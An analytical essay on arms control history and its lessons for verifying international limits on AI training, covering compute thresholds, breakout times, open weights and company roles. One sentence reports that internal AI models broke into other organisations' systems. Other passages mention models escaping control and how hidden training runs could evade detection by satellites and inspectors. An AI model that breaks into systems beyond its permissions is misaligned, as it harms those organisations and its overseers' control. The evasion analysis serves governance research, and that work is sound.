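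The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) explains that either side could call a meeting of the treaty's commission. Yet the commission did not meet on the dispute until late 2016. The United States named the missile only in late 2017 and described the alleged tests a year later. It showed evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

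Podvig and Woolf think the slow release of information made a settlement harder, because the two sides never agreed on the facts. The Obama administration also wanted Russia to admit the violation first, and Russia refused. But more openness might not have saved the treaty. Krepon guessed that Russian generals had long wanted these missiles back, and the Trump administration was sceptical of the treaty from the start. Washington's problem would recur with AI, because a government that learned of a secret training run from a spy or a hacked network could not show its proof without risking the source.

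### New START and the European treaties

In February 2023 President Putin openly suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data and notices, and the United States then did the same. Both said they would still observe the treaty's limits on weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. They had to base this judgement on satellites and other intelligence.

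In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. After the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the Russian foreign minister said his country would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Perry World House blames the failure to extend the treaty mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American worries about China's growing arsenal.

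Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. In December, Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that negotiations had still not begun.

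Two European agreements had already broken down. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass their photographs to Washington, and left in 2021 after they did not. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and its members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, after NATO countries refused to ratify an updated version until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four more years. Russia withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty.

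### Did the treaties change what states did?

These disputes were exceptions, and states have kept most arms agreements most of the time. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that states normally comply, and that most breaches come from vague wording or from states lacking the means to comply. They concluded that discussion and practical help work better than punishment. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom countered in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. If so, the record is weak evidence about whether states would keep a demanding agreement without strong enforcement.

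An example with invented numbers shows why more demanding agreements are harder to keep. Suppose two rivals each give up d units of weapons. Each gains 4d from the other's cuts and loses d² from its own. The loss grows faster than the cuts because each state gives up its least useful weapons first. If both comply, each gains 4d − d² overall. A state that cheats while its rival complies avoids the loss of d², so the gain from cheating grows as the cuts deepen.

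| Size of the cut, d | Gain if both comply | Extra gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling the cut raises the agreement's benefit by a third but makes cheating four times as tempting. States that expect only weak penalties may therefore choose the smaller cut and keep to it.

Some of the nuclear record fits this argument. Podvig and Woolf observe that by the time the superpowers banned nationwide missile defences in 1972, the US Senate had nearly cut off money for them and the Soviet Union had curtailed its own programme. The INF Treaty and START I required large cuts, but relations between the two countries had improved first.

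Critics of the selection argument have tried to separate the effect of signing from the kind of state that signs. The best-known attempt concerns a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had made this promise were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from which countries signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signers with non-signers that had looked similar beforehand, and still found an effect. Arms control has too few treaties for a similar test, and a hidden missile threatens other states more than a broken promise about payments does.

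A treaty can also be useful when it records what both sides already intend, because each can then plan on the other's restraint. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Russia and the United States designed their new nuclear forces on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. Without a treaty, planners may prepare for the worst, and both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries loaded every available warhead. This suggests that the treaties did little to create the will for restraint but helped restraint last once it existed.

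By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing would easily keep an agreement that limited training runs to a size neither planned to reach, so their compliance would be poor evidence that they would obey a lower limit later. The agreement could still give them monitoring equipment and a working commission. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems came after weaker ones.

Agreements may also fail just when states need them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that intense rivalry makes arms control most necessary and trust most difficult. Russia's suspension of New START during the Ukraine war and China's 2024 suspension of nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan both fit this pattern. The US-Soviet naval reviews, however, survived the invasion of Afghanistan. They were cheap and drew little publicity, and an AI incident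 channel might also last longer than a limit on training if it shared these traits.

### From detection to a finished model

Nuclear treaties were meant to give the injured party time to respond. "Breakout" is a move from compliance to a prohibited capability before others can react. The table compares several nuclear timescales with an AI example in which each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

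| Move | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Finishing the Krasnoyarsk radar after its discovery | About five years, by an American forecast |
| Enriching enough uranium for one bomb, Iran under its 2015 nuclear agreement | About a year |
| Adding reserve warheads to American submarines | Many months |
| Loading nuclear weapons onto American bombers | Days or weeks |
| Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 AI chips | 17 weeks |
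| Copying a one-terabyte model at 10 billion bits a second | 13 minutes |

The 17 weeks begin when training starts, and inspectors might not notice the run for some time. If they find it after nine weeks, they have eight left to establish the facts and persuade the operator to stop. Even if the operator stops, the weights saved by then already form a working model, which it could finish training elsewhere. Unlike Gorbachev, who could prove that he had torn down a radar, no government can prove that it has deleted every copy of a file.

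The bombers show that fast breakout is sometimes tolerable. Neither nuclear power could disarm its rival by loading a few hundred more bombs, so the rival had time to respond. Podvig and Woolf write that such treaties were deliberately designed to survive a significant violation. New START also limited launchers held in reserve, and an AI agreement could likewise limit idle chips. But if one model could give its owner a decisive advantage or escape control, there might be no time to respond safely. Military AI probably leaves more time. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a country that cheated might need years to turn a banned system into a military advantage.

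Open withdrawal raises a similar problem. A six-month notice period, like the INF Treaty's, would be longer than the training run in the table. That would help the other side if monitoring continued until the last day, but much less if the departing country switched off the monitors at once, as Russia stopped its data exchanges in 2023. A country that kept its limits after the other had left could also lose its lead quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

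### Who would respond to an AI violation

The mildest response to suspicion is closer inspection, such as extra visits to a data centre or reruns of more of its declared work. The suspected country has to allow the inspection, so it works best when that country is innocent or wants to preserve the agreement.

When another party cheats or leaves, a government can suspend its own limits without anyone's permission. This is the military restoration that Iklé described. It can rebalance the two forces in a nuclear treaty, and it fits military AI reasonably well. But if the agreement exists because large models might escape control, a second unrestricted training run restores the balance of power but also increases the danger.

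Cutting off the supply of AI chips would require cooperation from the countries that make them and their manufacturing equipment, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A cut-off could hurt a country that depends on imports. The threat is weaker against China, because American export controls already restrict what it can buy and it makes some chips itself. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan would have to punish the country it relies on for protection. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years, so a cut-off could not stop a training run that had only weeks to go.

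The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal includes economic sanctions for reluctant countries that need stronger incentives to join. The coalition, led by the United States and China, could put great pressure on a smaller state, but no higher authority could discipline either leader. The UN Security Council could not do so because both countries have a veto there.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher approach that needs no agreement. It predicts that states will deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. Sabotage is one of the few responses fast enough to stop a training run in progress. But a government acting on faulty intelligence might attack an ordinary data centre, and a nuclear-armed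 rival might retaliate.

Governments could gain time more safely by agreeing in advance on a short freeze. When one side presented evidence of a banned run, the other would have to stop the disputed chips within a day and preserve their records while the commission investigated. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, freezing 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million, which is small compared with the damage from a collapsed agreement. A cheat could refuse, but that would be an open violation, and the accuser would not have to reveal how it had found the site. The agreement would need to limit how many freezes each side could demand per year, or a side could use them to slow down a competitor that had done nothing wrong.

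## How AI differs from the weapons of past agreements

A freeze on disputed chips helps only if the chips are a good measure of the threat the other side fears. Nuclear and chemical treaties limited missiles, warheads and chemical agents, whose danger changed little from year to year. An AI agreement would have to limit a technology that changes much faster and belongs mostly to companies.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, attributes the success of past agreements to how much states wanted them and how workable they were. States want to restrict a weapon when it seems horrible, for instance because its users cannot avoid harming civilians, and when giving it up means losing little military advantage. A restriction is workable when the rule is clear, few countries have to accept it, and those countries can follow it and check that the others do too. Most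 of the world has banned chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the nuclear powers have only limited their arsenals, because no other weapon gives them as much political power.

### Compute as a measure of capability

Inspectors cannot physically measure a model's abilities, so most proposals limit the compute used to train it. This works as long as a given amount of compute produces about the same ability from year to year, which may not be the case. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order would not have covered them.

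Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training methods improve. They combined scores from many tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b rises as methods improve. In comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained in the same way, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. If plutonium improved at that rate, the amount that worries nuclear inspectors would fall from 8 kilograms to 1.3 kilograms after a year and 220 grams after two.

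The estimate is uncertain because k comes from only three families of four models each, and the yearly gain could be anything from zero to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) used an older estimate of about threefold.

An example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cautious figure for an Nvidia H100. In 90 days it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. The table shows how many chips would later be needed to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

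| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 900 |
| 50 times | 640 | 13 |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres only if they hold at least about 10,000 such chips. The run would need fewer chips than that after about eight months at the sixfold rate, or 13 months at the threefold rate. To keep out the same models, a compute limit would also have to fall every year. If it started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would take a little over two and a half years to reach 10²⁴, the strict limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

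A hidden project might not get the full benefit of new training methods, because many of them help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented case in which a method saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In the example above, the run shrinks only to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year, so the loss of benefit would probably be modest at first.

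Companies have looked for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures and a list of drawbacks. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Much of the improvement can come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and the share of AI research that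 AI does itself. These measures are more closely related to the danger than a chip count is, but a rival would find them much harder to check.

Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute limits. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He also pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Other evidence supports him. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model, although about half of the notable models in the database have no figure. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute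 and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Some of those chips serve customers, but a company that could do without chips would not spend so much on them.

Tracking chips individually is the best answer to falling thresholds, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to remain workable as thresholds fall. However, the cost of tracking rises as more owners become able to break the rules.

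In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, rather than limiting single training runs. Companies would first disclose how they divide their compute, and auditors would verify the figures. In the paper's illustration, the capped share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and most of the freed chips serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, and they expect governments to need a stronger agreement by then. The plan does not require anyone to know how much compute is dangerous, but it cannot cover data centres that the auditors don't know about.

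### Copying and open weights

A country that gives away a missile no longer has it, but a company that publishes a model's weights keeps the model, and everyone who downloads the weights has it too. These open-weight models have been catching up with the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Lamberth and Scharre noted that open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. If nobody restricts publication, a dangerous ability stays with the companies that first developed it for roughly as long as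 these gaps last.

Copies of a model also spread without the owner's consent. Somebody leaked the weights of Meta's early LLaMA model on an internet message board. A developer can copy much of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. White House officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models.

Compute becomes a much weaker control once a model exists, because running a model takes far less compute than training one. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so its owner could run it on the 16 chips that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft leaves unmonitored.

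Cyber weapons have the same problem. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, other hackers had used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

Governments can act before there is anything to copy, by limiting training or controlling release. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks in 2026. But after American technology companies objected to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the government exempted those models from its framework for new releases. China has made open models central to its AI strategy, so it would probably have to give up more than the United States under a shared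 rule on publication. President Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, and some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict open models if they caused security problems.

Copying a model's weights does less damage to some agreements than to others. A thief with 13 chips can ask the model for help with a weapon, but cannot run thousands of copies to do AI research. An agreement to slow the AI race between the United States and China could therefore survive a leak that would ruin an agreement to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists. Publishing the weights also helps inspectors, because they can test the model without asking anyone's permission.

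### Companies that own the technology

Governments owned the missiles they limited, but the most capable AI models belong to companies, whose leaders now take part in international politics. Brookings (2026) reported that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat at the table with the heads of the G7 governments when they met in France in June 2026.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that they wanted governments to prepare the means to slow the research, not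 to slow it immediately.

The next day the statement had 1,224 signatures, including those of Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). In an early count using LinkedIn staff numbers, almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Amodo said the signers came from all the major developers, but Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

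The endorsements committed neither company to slow down. That same month, both had disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no company can risk slowing down alone.

Chemical industry trade associations advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention for years, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections before the text was final. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical manufacturers' association lobbied for the treaty. Member states were going to restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the association feared that its industry would lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the US stayed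 out.

AI companies have more to lose from an agreement than chemical companies did. Nerve gas earned the chemical companies nothing, so the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly subjected them to inspections and paperwork, but a limit on training would restrict the AI companies' most valuable product. Because that product is so valuable, they also have a reason to support a limit that binds their competitors. An inspectorate would have far fewer companies to deal with than the OPCW does.

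AI companies still largely decide how much outsiders may see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the American evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR deep access and let it publish its main conclusions freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still say what kind of evidence was missing. The arrangement resembles managed access, except that Anthropic had no duty to make up for what it withheld, as a chemical plant does.

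In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since said it plans to go further and give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could withdraw this offer, so a law would be more dependable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass laws that bind its companies, and some American states have begun to pass similar laws for AI. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models.

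### When one side may win outright

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to nuclear limits once they were roughly equal. Talks began in 1969, as the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles. The 1972 agreement allowed it about 1,600 land-based missiles against 1,054 American ones. The United States accepted this partly because it had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. Either country could destroy the other whatever the exact numbers, so neither had to fear a small disadvantage.

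A small lead in AI could be more dangerous if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Suppose countries A and B each advance by one unit of capability a month, and A is six units ahead. At 100 units, AI can do most of the research and a country's progress triples. When A reaches 100, B is at 94. B needs six months to reach 100, and by then A is at 118. A is still six months ahead, but its lead in capability has grown from 6 units to 18. If progress keeps accelerating, that lead will keep growing. Nobody knows whether it would let A overpower B or only give A a commercial advantage.

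The uncertainty makes a deal hard to design. The country behind would object to a freeze at current levels because it would preserve the other's lead. The leading country would object to a common limit somewhat above both levels because its rival could catch up while it waited. Lamberth and Scharre add that armed forces that see AI as "game-changing" may refuse restrictions even if they are wrong. Before the September 2026 talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress saw some hope in this, since Chinese cooperation might change his calculation.

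For now, however, the leading developers are close together. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, so less than five months separated them. Most of those models were American, but the gap for open-weight models suggests that China is not far behind. The comparison covers only public models, and a company may have a much stronger one that it hasn't released. Even so, the United States and China may be more evenly matched now than they will be once AI does most of the research, which is a reason to negotiate early.

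States have also accepted openly unequal limits. Under the naval treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. In return, the two countries agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan left the system in 1936. A similar trade for AI would be harder to write because rivals may disagree about who is ahead and by how much, whereas everyone could measure a battleship.

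Public test scores might at least give warning that a lead is growing. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations in which nothing had changed, so it is better suited to prompting questions than to proving a violation.

### Software inside ordinary weapons

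Limits on military AI are hard to verify because an outsider cannot see the AI. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. The cameras on an autonomous vehicle may be visible, but not the program that interprets the pictures. Even if inspectors examined the program, the owner could install a different one after they left, which is much quicker than building another missile.

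Engineers could build the permitted program into hardware that nobody can rewrite, or install devices that report every change. But if an army fixed a fault in its drones just before a battle, the devices would report the change, and its rivals might think it had broken the agreement.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting something visible rather than software. If governments fear swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles of certain ranges whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But governments find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, and small armed drones have become essential to both armies in Ukraine. The approach may suit weapons that are still rare, such as large uncrewed armed vessels.

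Another option is to regulate what a weapon does, as the proposed incident agreement for uncrewed ships would. A rival could see whether the ships complied without knowing how their software worked. This approach would not work for AI that advises a president on nuclear use, because outsiders cannot observe it. For software, states have so far mainly tried to restrict conduct. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies recorded fewer Chinese break-ins afterwards, though the decline had begun the year before. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

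Rules on conduct fail when their drafters guess wrong about the technology. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without breaking the letter of the rule. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power. It has held so far, although armies lost little by accepting it.

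Accidents can also destroy a rule that both sides wanted. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German crews strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars that found violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could start the same sequence, so a rule for such weapons would need an agreed way of explaining accidents.

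### Which precedents resemble AI

The table scores four kinds of weapon by how closely they resemble AI, from 0 (hardly at all) to 2 (closely). The scores are judgements, and the total weights every row equally. Biological and cyber weapons come out closest to AI, and no treaty provides inspectors for either. But AI is somewhat easier to control than this comparison suggests, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories. Neither biological nor cyber weapons depend on anything so easy to trace.

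| Feature of AI | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physical input is an unstable measure of the danger | 0: a bomb still needs kilograms of material | 0: military use still takes tonnes | 1: a small sample can grow, and equipment is getting cheaper | 2: an ordinary computer may be enough |
| Anyone with a copy can make more | 0: plutonium cannot be copied | 0: recipes spread, but each batch needs a plant | 2: living agents multiply | 2: code copies freely |
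| Companies hold the technology | 0: governments own the weapons | 1: companies own the ingredients and plants | 1: companies own much of the equipment | 2: companies find software flaws and sell attack tools |
| A lead may be decisive | 1: possibly during the American monopoly, not between large arsenals | 0: masks and protective suits reduce the effect | 0: disease is hard to aim and may spread back | 0: an advantage often ends when the victim repairs the flaw |
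| Outsiders cannot count it | 0: they can count missiles and launchers | 1: stocks can be hidden but leave traces | 2: weapons work can look like medical research | 2: the code is invisible until someone uses it |
| Total out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Treaty with inspectors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
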